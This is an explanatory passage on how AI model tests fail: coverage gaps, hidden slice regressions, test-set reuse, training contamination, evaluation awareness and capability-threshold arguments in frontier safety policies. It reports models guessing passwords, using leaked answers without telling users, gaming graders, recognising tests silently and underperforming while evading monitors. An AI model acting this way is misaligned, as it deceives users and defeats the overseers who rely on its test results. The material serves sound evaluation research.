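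These tests will trigger any fault that appears whenever two particular values occur together, but they may miss a fault that needs three. Suppose the chatbot invents a policy only when someone asks about gift vouchers, in Polish, after more than 50 messages. There are 400 combinations of topic, language and length, and the 80 tests include 80 of them, so the chance that they include this one is one in five. The 80 tests can cover at most 43% of all possible triples of values.

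A single passing test is usually weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software, because the model's output can vary randomly between runs. Each pair of topic and language occurs in only one of the 80 tests. If the chatbot fails half the time on gift vouchers in Polish, it has an even chance of passing that test, and the report will list the pair as covered. As the calculations for rare failures showed, it takes 29 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. Doing that for every pair would take 2,320 runs.

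Testers can also use a computer to find the conditions to test. Kim and colleagues describe a method called Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to reduce each input to a few underlying features and counts how many combinations of those features the tests include. This count correlated strongly with fault detection, which suggests that coverage measures may work better when they count combinations of input features rather than single neurons.

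### How an average hides a slice

Even when a suite covers a situation well, a team that looks only at the total score can miss a failure there. Suppose 5% of the cases belong to one slice, a subgroup with a shared feature such as a language. The old version of the model gets 90% of cases right, both overall and on the slice. The new version falls to 50% on the slice and stays at 90% elsewhere, so the total drops by 0.05 × 40, or two percentage points. An improvement of just over two points on the other cases would bring the total back to 90%.

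In the shop's suite of 200 questions, the slice has ten cases, and the number correct falls from nine to five. That is a serious loss for the customers concerned but weak statistical evidence that the model got worse. If four cases newly fail and none newly pass, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.125. With dozens of slices, a few will show drops this large by chance. Reporting each slice separately therefore helps only if the slices are large enough or someone reads the failures.

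In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) built a system that creates slices automatically and predicts which of them a change has damaged. They tested it on a coding agent and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. CASPER first uses the old version's logs to measure ten features of how the agent worked, such as the share of its steps spent on testing. An evolutionary search then groups the tasks so that tasks in the same slice have similar features and the old version either solved most of them or failed most of them. Each slice had 5 to 19 tasks.

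Muse and colleagues looked at four changes, two to the underlying model and two to the agent's instructions.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Revised rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
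| Tool calls in place of typed commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the total while some slices got worse. A slice counts as worse after a single additional failure, so some of these losses are probably due to chance. The search is designed to group tasks that the old version solved into the same slices. If the old version solved every task in a slice, partly by luck, that slice can only stay the same or get worse on the next run. Running the unchanged agent twice would have shown how many slices get worse without any change to the agent, but Muse and colleagues don't report doing this.

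After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version and uses the results to rank the slices from most to least likely to have regressed. Muse and colleagues scored the rankings by how early the regressed slices appeared. CASPER beat a random order for all four changes, by 8% to 49%. With one task per slice, or about a tenth of the suite, the gains were 8% to 34%.

Random order is a weak baseline, though. CASPER already has data on some of the new version's failures, and a simple ranking by those failures might do nearly as well. Muse and colleagues also tried 12 variants and reported the best one for each change, which inflates the result. With four tasks per slice, the agent has run at least 208 of the 500 tasks, and a team that can run that many might prefer to run them all.

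Slices seem more useful for investigating changes than for blocking them. Muse and colleagues start from the idea that a regression test should fail if any slice falls below its threshold, which could be the old version's score. That rule would have blocked all four changes, including the one that raised the total by almost 25 points. A team could instead choose a few large slices in advance, such as one for each major language, block changes that fail on any of those, and only track the rest.

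### Test prompts and real use

Coverage also depends on how closely the tests resemble what people send to the model. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each text into a list of numbers in two ways, one based on its words and the other on a neural network's representation of its meaning, and then measured how similar the texts were.

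| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real queries. On other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region. The figures in the table are consistent with a narrow region, but the distance between the benchmarks is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

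The difference matters however many prompts a test contains. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers questions correctly on every topic except gift vouchers, and one test question in 1,000 is about them. It would probably answer many test questions in a row without an error. If half of the customers ask about vouchers in December, half of the replies could be wrong.

But the comparison covers only ordinary use. Safety benchmarks imitate people who want harmful help, so we should expect their prompts to differ from everyday questions. Kaur can't tell from the data whether those prompts resemble real attacks. Finding out would require a large collection of real attacks, including ones in other languages, in code or disguised as role-play. Kaur knows of no such public collection and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

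Requests with similar wording can also differ in risk, and a model can respond very differently to two requests that a measuring program rates as similar. Kaur therefore also recommends reporting how consistently a model responds when testers rephrase a request, and how often it fails against kinds of attack that its developers held back from the test set.

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model avoids much of the mismatch for ordinary users. It is less suited to testing against attackers, who will write new prompts once they can practise on the new model.

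### Disclosing the gaps

Developers can't remove every gap, but they can report the ones they know about. Kaur proposes a form on which they would report the distance between the test prompts and each part of real use, with separate entries for attackers and ordinary customers.

Automated audits need this kind of disclosure as much as fixed suites do. In these audits, one model generates situations and plays the user, and a grader reads the resulting conversations. An audit can run thousands of conversations, but it covers only situations that the auditing model generates and can simulate convincingly. The grader can catch only problems that are visible in the transcript.

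Readers who know that Anthropic screened its training environments with older, less capable models can give less weight to those passes, especially for shortcuts that take skill to find. They can also use the detection limit that OpenAI's researchers stated for their replay method to judge how much weight to give its results.

Developers can disclose only the gaps they have noticed. To look for others, a team can check whether each incident from live use involved a situation it had counted as covered. If most did, the test suite needs more cases for each situation, and if most didn't, the list of situations to test is too short.

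## How reuse, training and recognition weaken a test

A test suite with good coverage can still lose its value if developers use its results to choose between versions, if training teaches a model the answers, or if a model recognises that it is being tested. In each case the score can stay high or rise while the property the test is meant to measure does not improve.

### Choosing versions by their scores

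Suppose the online shop tries 20 rewordings of its chatbot's instructions. Each version has a true rate of 89%, just below the shop's 90% threshold, and each version's failures are independent of the others'. On the shop's 200 questions, the best of the 20 would score about 93% on average. The shop would pick that version, which would almost certainly pass the gate but still average 89% on fresh questions.

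The same thing happens more slowly when a team spends months changing a chatbot and keeping whatever raises its test score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting. The usual margins of error assume that the developers had no contact with the test set, and each result they see weakens that assumption.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, presented a system that calculates how many labelled examples a test set needs if a team wants to use it repeatedly. The team writes a condition using the accuracy of the new model (*n*), the accuracy of the old one (*o*), and the share of predictions on which they differ (*d*). For example,

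*n* − *o* > 0.02 ± 0.01

requires the new model to be more than two percentage points more accurate, and tells the system to measure the difference to within one point. A team that wants to avoid sudden changes for its users can add *d* < 0.1 ± 0.01, which limits the changed predictions to 10%. The team also sets the reliability it wants, such as 99.99%, and the number of models it expects to test before it replaces the test set.

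With a margin of one point, a measured gain above three points meets the condition and a gain below one point fails it. Anything in between is unknown, like Bhardwaj's inconclusive verdict, but ease.ml/ci still has to return a pass or a fail. Its "fp-free" mode (free of false positives) treats unknown as a fail to exclude false passes, while its "fn-free" mode (free of false negatives) treats unknown as a pass to exclude false fails. Both guarantees hold only with the chosen reliability, and each mode makes the other error more likely. For example, a model with a true gain of 2.5 points would usually fail in fp-free mode.

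### Why 32 verdicts need 157,000 labels

The number of labels comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a test has *N* independent examples, the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most e<sup>−2*N*ε²</sup>. Setting this equal to δ, the risk the team will accept, and solving for *N* gives

*N* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a reliability of 99.99%, δ is 0.0001 and ln(1/δ) is 9.21. Measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) therefore takes 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 labels.

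Now suppose the team tests 32 models. If the developers never see the results, which ease.ml/ci can email to somebody else, none of the models depends on the test set. But there are 32 chances of a misleading result instead of one. Allowing each test a risk of δ/32 keeps the total risk below δ and raises the requirement to about 63,000 labels.

If the developers see each verdict, they can choose the next model in response to it. The first model is fixed in advance, but there are two possible second models, one for each verdict on the first. There are four possible third models, and the number doubles with each further verdict. After 32 verdicts there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible sequences of verdicts, or about 4.3 billion.

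Renggli and colleagues assume that the developers learn nothing about the test set except these verdicts. Someone could then, in principle, write out the whole tree of possible models before the first test, and no model in the tree would depend on the test data. The system has to make a misleading result unlikely for every model in the tree, so it allows each a risk of δ/2<sup>32</sup>:

*N* = ln(2<sup>32</sup>/δ) / (2ε²) = (32 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) = (22.18 + 9.21) / 0.0002 ≈ 157,000

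The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of histories, so the billions of histories raise it only 3.4-fold. Using a separate test set for each of the 32 models would take about two million labels.

| What the developers see | Histories | Labels for one-point precision | Labels for five-point precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on one model | 1 | 46,000 | 1,800 |
| Nothing, for 32 models | 32 | 63,000 | 2,500 |
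| Every verdict, for 32 models | 2<sup>32</sup> | 157,000 | 6,300 |

Most developers see more than a pass-fail verdict. If they see each score to the nearest percentage point, there are 101 possible answers instead of two, and by the same argument the test needs about 784,000 labels. If they also read the failed cases, which is usually the best way to find out what went wrong, the calculation no longer offers a useful guarantee. Small suites give only weak guarantees even when developers see only verdicts. For the shop's 200 questions and a reliability of 95%, the formula gives a margin of nearly nine percentage points for one model, and 25 points after 32 visible verdicts.

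Comparing two models takes more labels because the system has to measure each model's accuracy to within half a percentage point. With 32 visible verdicts, this requires about 642,000 labels. However, successive versions usually agree on most examples, which Renggli and colleagues use to reduce the number of labels. If the two versions differ on no more than 10% of examples, about 67,000 labels are enough. People need to label only the examples on which the versions disagree, or about 2,200 for each new model.

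They tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in messages. The developers would have liked it to accept their eighth and last model, but under all three conditions it kept the seventh, in line with the models' accuracy on the test data.

### Retiring test sets and hiding scores

To limit the effects of reuse, ease.ml/ci retires test sets. The system counts how often the team has used the current set and raises an alarm when the count reaches the agreed limit. The team then supplies a new set and can give the old one to the developers for everyday work. *Dive into Deep Learning* similarly recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark challenges and demoting the old one after each round.

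In a mode that needs fewer labels, developers see every verdict, but the system requires a new test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the only possible history is a series of fails, so 63,000 labels are enough for up to 32 models. This works well when passes are rare, but a team whose second model passes has to start again with a new set.

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. That rate may be realistic for sorting photos, but judging whether a long reply gives dangerous help takes longer. For most safety tests, a team will have to accept a wider margin or replace the test set more often than it would like.

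*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to limit what developers learn from each test in competitions where teams repeatedly submit models to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point on a 100-point scale, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many models the team submits, so most submissions reveal very little.

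For *k* submissions and *N* test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log *k* / *N*)<sup>1/3</sup>. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of *k*. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) illustrates the difference using simulated data with shuffled answers, so there was nothing real to learn. When the leaderboard showed full scores, an analyst who kept adding the best-looking features improved the leaderboard score but worsened the final score. The Ladder revealed only a few of those features.

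A team can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also isn't suited to regression testing, because it returns the old score whether a new version got worse or stayed the same.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

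These calculations cover the worst case, in which developers make the most misleading choices. Real developers seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It compared the public ranking, which contestants could consult throughout, with the final ranking on data used only once. An earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

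The ImageNet benchmark shows a similar pattern. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images, yet the best models still did well on newly collected ones. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images. Their accuracy was 11% to 14% lower, but the researchers who collected the new images attributed most of the drop to differences between the two sets.

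Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set raises reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 small models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings and picked the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test set. Picking by the test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a standard set of photos and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning every model on the test set did not change which model was best on any of the five tasks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no such harm from tuning in about 60% of the runs it analysed.

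These results are more reassuring for rankings than for gates. Inflation that every model shares doesn't change a ranking, but a gate compares a score with a fixed threshold, so two extra points can turn a fail into a pass. When Fregonara and colleagues gave the advantage to only one model, 18 of the 40 changed rank. The old version in a regression test may have a similar advantage, because the team chose it partly for doing well on the same cases. A sound new version can then look like a regression.

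Their settings were also chosen at random, without using earlier results. Developers who read and repair each failure will fit the test more closely than random choices do. The largest inflation occurred on the smallest of the five datasets, which still had 2,767 examples, far more than many test suites for language models have.

### Test items in the training data

Even when a developer sees only verdicts and so learns little about individual test cases, the model can see the cases themselves during training. Language models learn from web text, which includes published benchmarks, their solutions and discussions of them. A model that has seen a question with its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar question.

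To check whether a model has trained on a test, developers can search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, although this misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, but they can give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word, or compare its scores on old items with those on equally difficult new ones. A correct answer that depends on something the task never mentioned also suggests that the model has seen the test, as when some models solved faulty SWE-bench Verified tasks.

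Training material can also resemble a test without sharing any text. For example, the shop might train its chatbot on thousands of refund questions written from the same template as its test questions. A search for matching text would find nothing, but the chatbot may have learned to handle only that template. The best check is a second test of the same property, written by different people with different tools.

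Anthropic states in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that, except where marked, its alignment tests don't use the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs that it uses in training. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't check it because the training data isn't public. Tests and training are also hard to keep separate once test results influence training. After finding that its models guessed passwords at login screens, Anthropic added training environments that discourage such shortcuts. A later model that passes the login test may have learned to behave well only at login screens. In that case, Anthropic's test on unfamiliar computer tasks, where Mythos 5.1 took shortcuts about 15% of the time, would be better evidence.

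An answer can also leak through the test environment. To study honesty, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were in the project files, for example in a newer copy of the software or in a change that had been reversed. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Such a leak can distort a coding score because a copied solution would pass the task's tests, and in most cases the model's final report wouldn't reveal where the solution came from. The 70.1% figure doesn't measure how much test material was in the model's training data.

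### Reasoning about the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model may learn about graders as well as tasks. Anthropic calls it grader awareness when a model reasons about how its work will be scored. During Mythos 5.1's training, an older Claude model read transcripts and flagged such reasoning, but only where the prompt hadn't mentioned a grader.

At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the long coding episodes contained grader awareness. The rate then stayed fairly constant, so this stage of training doesn't seem to have caused the awareness. On matched coding tasks, the rate was similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 5. In alignment and harmlessness training environments, it was around 5% at the end of training. Anthropic considers grader awareness more worrying there, since a model that thinks about how a grader will judge its ethics might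 undermine oversight.

Reasoning about a grader is often harmless. A careful programmer also considers what a hidden test might check, and Anthropic doesn't think most of the flagged cases involved gaming the grader. But when a model reasons this way, its good behaviour in a graded episode could be aimed at getting a good grade, and that aim may be absent in ordinary use.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

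Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, which could produce a false pass. It might also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. This matters for any argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

The simplest way to measure awareness is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. This misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. Testers can also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the answer doesn't show whether the model recognised the test at the time.

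Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. They record its internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test, then average the differences. The result is a "probe", a direction in that activity that they can look for in other conversations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 such pairs for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For every model, the probe at the best layer ranked a benchmark prompt as more test-like than a real user's prompt in over 70% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

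The researchers then compared the probes' scores with what the models wrote. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no better than for a random direction. Yet when the researchers artificially pushed a model's internal activity in the "test" direction, the model generally mentioned tests more often.

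A low rate of voiced awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a test. A successful probe isn't conclusive either, because it may be responding partly to differences in topic, style and length between benchmark prompts and real ones. Each model's figure also comes from the best-scoring of many layers, which is a small case of the selection effect described above.

### What the 2026 system cards found

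Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested in about 6% of the transcripts from its automated audit, substantially more often than earlier models did. Most of these cases came from the most extreme scenarios, such as one about fraud in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulated environment for evaluating an AI agent.

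Anthropic also compared three kinds of audit scenario with real coding sessions, using probes and the model's own ratings of how realistic each transcript was. When the auditing model invented the whole scenario and simulated every tool, both measures distinguished it from real use. When the scenario was invented but the tools were real, the model's ratings did not distinguish it. When Anthropic built the scenario from a real session, the probes could not distinguish it from real use, but the ratings did somewhat better.

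Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the real sessions it used for comparison. It compared the scenarios built from real sessions with the original transcripts, which Sonnet 5 hadn't written. The probes rated those transcripts as more test-like than Sonnet 5's own sessions, while the model rated them as less test-like. So the results depend on which "real" transcripts are used as well as on how realistic the test is.

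The September card for Mythos 5.1 adds evidence that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In one audit conversation, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but the tool's output included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". In other cases, the model seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway, so awareness doesn't always improve the score. These examples come mostly from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged and from an early snapshot, so they don't show how common such awareness is.

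Anthropic found little deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In the clearest case for Sonnet 5, a version without safeguards considered giving a superficial answer on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, then decided against it. For Mythos 5.1, a grader model examined 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging.

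Even if the grader never misses a case, finding none in a sample of 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6% by the rule of three, and finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with a rate of up to 1%. More seriously, if a model deliberately underperformed and the transcript showed no sign of it, the grader could not tell this from an honest mistake.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

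The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added remarks about being in a test to models' reasoning, or removed them, and found that the rate of covert actions changed. It also describes a model that researchers had trained to add notes about data types to its code only during tests. When they pushed its internal activity towards "real use", it added fewer notes. This result shows that a model can behave differently in tests, though this one did so only because the researchers had trained it to.

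Aranguri and Bloom (2026) provide less direct evidence. They found that voiced awareness of being tested often goes with safer behaviour across models. This link may overstate the effect of awareness, because the scenarios that look most like tests also tend to be the most alarming, and a model might be cautious in them even if it believed they were real. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models with knowledge of how evaluations are designed can score as safer even when they never mention a test. If so, published descriptions of safety tests could affect later models trained on them.

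Knecht and colleagues (2026), whom Heidari and colleagues cite, found that models' awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour. Anthropic likewise describes "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But Heidari and colleagues mention one outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced this awareness so often.

A small average effect can still distort a test for rare harm. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds harmful behaviour in ten, a rate of 1%, and the model recognised the test in 60 others. If it would have behaved harmfully in a fifth of those 60 had it thought they were real, the true rate would be 2.2%, more than double. The importance of such cases also depends on which tests the model recognises. The ones Sonnet 5 recognised were mostly extreme scenarios, where a failure would be most serious.

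A model that acts recklessly when it believes it is in a simulation can also cause harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic now tests what its models do once they have concluded that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 took dangerous actions in these scenarios much less often than Mythos 5.

### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build tests from real use so that models can't tell the two apart. OpenAI does this for chatbots by replaying real conversations with a new model. Agents are harder to test this way because the tester can't let them delete real files or spend real money. Anthropic copies its internal code into isolated computers and has the auditing model continue real coding sessions from there. For Sonnet 5, it included 86 scenarios based on real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work.

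Measurements for Sonnet 5 suggest that using real sessions makes the audit more realistic, but Anthropic uses them sparingly because relying on a few would fit the audit too closely to those situations. A session also contains the original model's words and actions, and the model being tested may notice that it would have acted differently. Small flaws in the isolated computer can also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

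Real sessions also rarely include emergencies. A company has plenty of transcripts in which an agent repairs a bug, but few or none in which it discovers a crime or gets a chance to copy itself to another server. Testers have to invent those scenarios, so tests are hardest to make realistic in the situations where the model's behaviour matters most. Testers can still measure how well the model distinguishes each group of scenarios from real sessions, publish that figure next to the results, and give less weight to a pass in any group that the model easily recognises as tests.

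## Capability thresholds as pass-fail tests

Most of the tests so far check whether a model behaves well. The largest developers also test whether a model could help cause a disaster, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and then decides whether each new model has reached it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and includes such thresholds among the policies' common elements.

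### The rule-out argument

Developers usually conclude that a model is below a threshold by an argument with two premises:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would score above *T* on this test.
2. This model scored below *T*.
3. Therefore, this model lacks the dangerous ability.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this argument company policy. The company accepts the risk from a model that appears to have reached no threshold, "because it should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

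OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the "Critical" level in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI reports results for Astra and, on most of the tests, for a version without the usual refusals. On three tests, where higher is better, the best scores were 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, the best score was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. No score met its threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

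Noise can make the second premise false when a score is close to the line, but more testing can fix that. The first premise is harder to check. OpenAI says it is difficult to choose a line for three of the four tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A red team can try its methods on a model with a planted fault, but no developer has identified a model with Critical abilities in biology, so nobody can check that such a model would score above these lines.

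Several tests help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Suppose a dangerous model would score below the threshold on a given test 20% of the time, and a harmless one 90% of the time. One low score divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Four independent low scores would divide them by about 410. But if whatever makes a dangerous model score low on one test makes it score low on all four, the four low scores divide the odds by no more than 4.5.

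### How a dangerous model could score below the line

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, more time, tools or extra training. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, so it would have failed a test with a 24-hour limit.

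OpenAI acknowledges that its test results are a lower bound on what the model can do. This weakens the argument that a score below the threshold rules out the capability, because better elicitation might have raised the model's score from 0.45 to above the threshold of 0.75.

In a 2024 review of its own compliance, recorded in a public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also found that some of its tests had left out standard techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities low. More help can raise scores, however. In one biological design task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of computing instead of two, and twice the text allowance. The model's results improved on every measure.

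Refusals also lower scores. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90%, which changed the verdict. Astra had answered 38 questions correctly and had refused or given deliberately incomplete answers to 16. Ten correct answers among those 16 would have brought it up to the threshold. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it probably has the knowledge that the threshold is meant to detect.

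Google DeepMind points out that attackers may put much more effort into elicitation than a developer puts into assessing risk, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for automated AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder at that than it does.

The tasks may also be a poor match for the danger. OpenAI is retiring a protein test with a 30% threshold. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%, and Astra scored 0.0%. Both scores are far below the threshold, but a drop to zero in a generally stronger model might mean the test measures something other than skill in biology. OpenAI found a different flaw in the test. Some earlier snapshots worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test environment. Another retired test used a second model's predictions, instead of laboratory results, to grade designs. On such a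 test, a model could gain marks by copying the grader's mistakes or lose marks for being right where the grader was wrong.

Finally, a model might score low on purpose. Developers have found few signs of this, but when researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform without the monitors detecting it. Those experiments show only that the model could hide an ability, but they still weaken the first premise, which assumes that the model is trying or that someone would notice if it weren't.

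### Why a score above the line settles little

The rule-out argument supports no conclusion about a model that scores above *T*, because a dangerous model would score that high but harmless models might too.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second test confirmed an ability for which the perfect score had been only weak evidence.

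OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity leaves room for judgement. One way to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI nevertheless classified Astra as Critical.

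On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Until its firm finding on 1 September, OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed unless someone could show otherwise. A weak test causes delay under that default, but could let a dangerous model through under the opposite one.

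### Lines below the real limit

Since a model can improve between tests, developers often set a warning threshold below the capability level they consider dangerous. How far below depends on how often they test.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a sixfold buffer measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with efficiency, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. Suppose a model reaches the warning line at an effective compute of *w* and becomes dangerous at 6*w*. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model that was just below the line at one test will have less than 4*w* at the next, which is two-thirds of the dangerous level. With a threefold buffer, it could pass the dangerous level before the next test.

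The calculation works only if the developer knows how ability grows with effective compute. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It removed the figure from the policy. Models also improve after training, through better tools and prompts, so the policy included a time limit. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lengthened the limit from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left teams less time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

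Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are designed to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before its next full assessment. Google DeepMind (2024) originally promised to test models often enough to get notice before one reached such a level. The current framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

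When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and plans a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, and the company can also test more often or adjust its thresholds when progress speeds up. But a threshold offers little protection against wishful thinking if the developer can move it after a model has crossed it.

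### The current frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use capability thresholds, but describe and assess them differently. OpenAI's version is the oldest. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from before any OpenAI model had reached the Critical level.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025) |
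| Thresholds | Known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | "Critical" levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| Evidence | Tests, expert trials and a written argument | Early-warning tests, then expert analysis | Tests with indicative lines, then expert assessment |
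| Effect of crossing | The safeguards planned for that threshold | A response plan, usually with stronger security and limits on use | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the document doesn't detail the capability tests or yet specify responses to the Critical level. OpenAI had to work out much of its response to Astra in the summer of 2026. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, partly because of a separate security incident. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed to go beyond the current framework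 and would revise it.

The companies can also set different thresholds on the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set of virology questions on which 36 experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert in the top fifth would score. A model that scored 27% would therefore exceed only Anthropic's threshold. Current models score far above both, so the difference no longer affects any decision.

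### The Mythos 5.1 results

Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 produced almost every kind of result a threshold test can give. The first four rows below are about known biological weapons, and the last is about online influence campaigns.

| Test | Score | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long task | 0.81 | 0.80 | Above |
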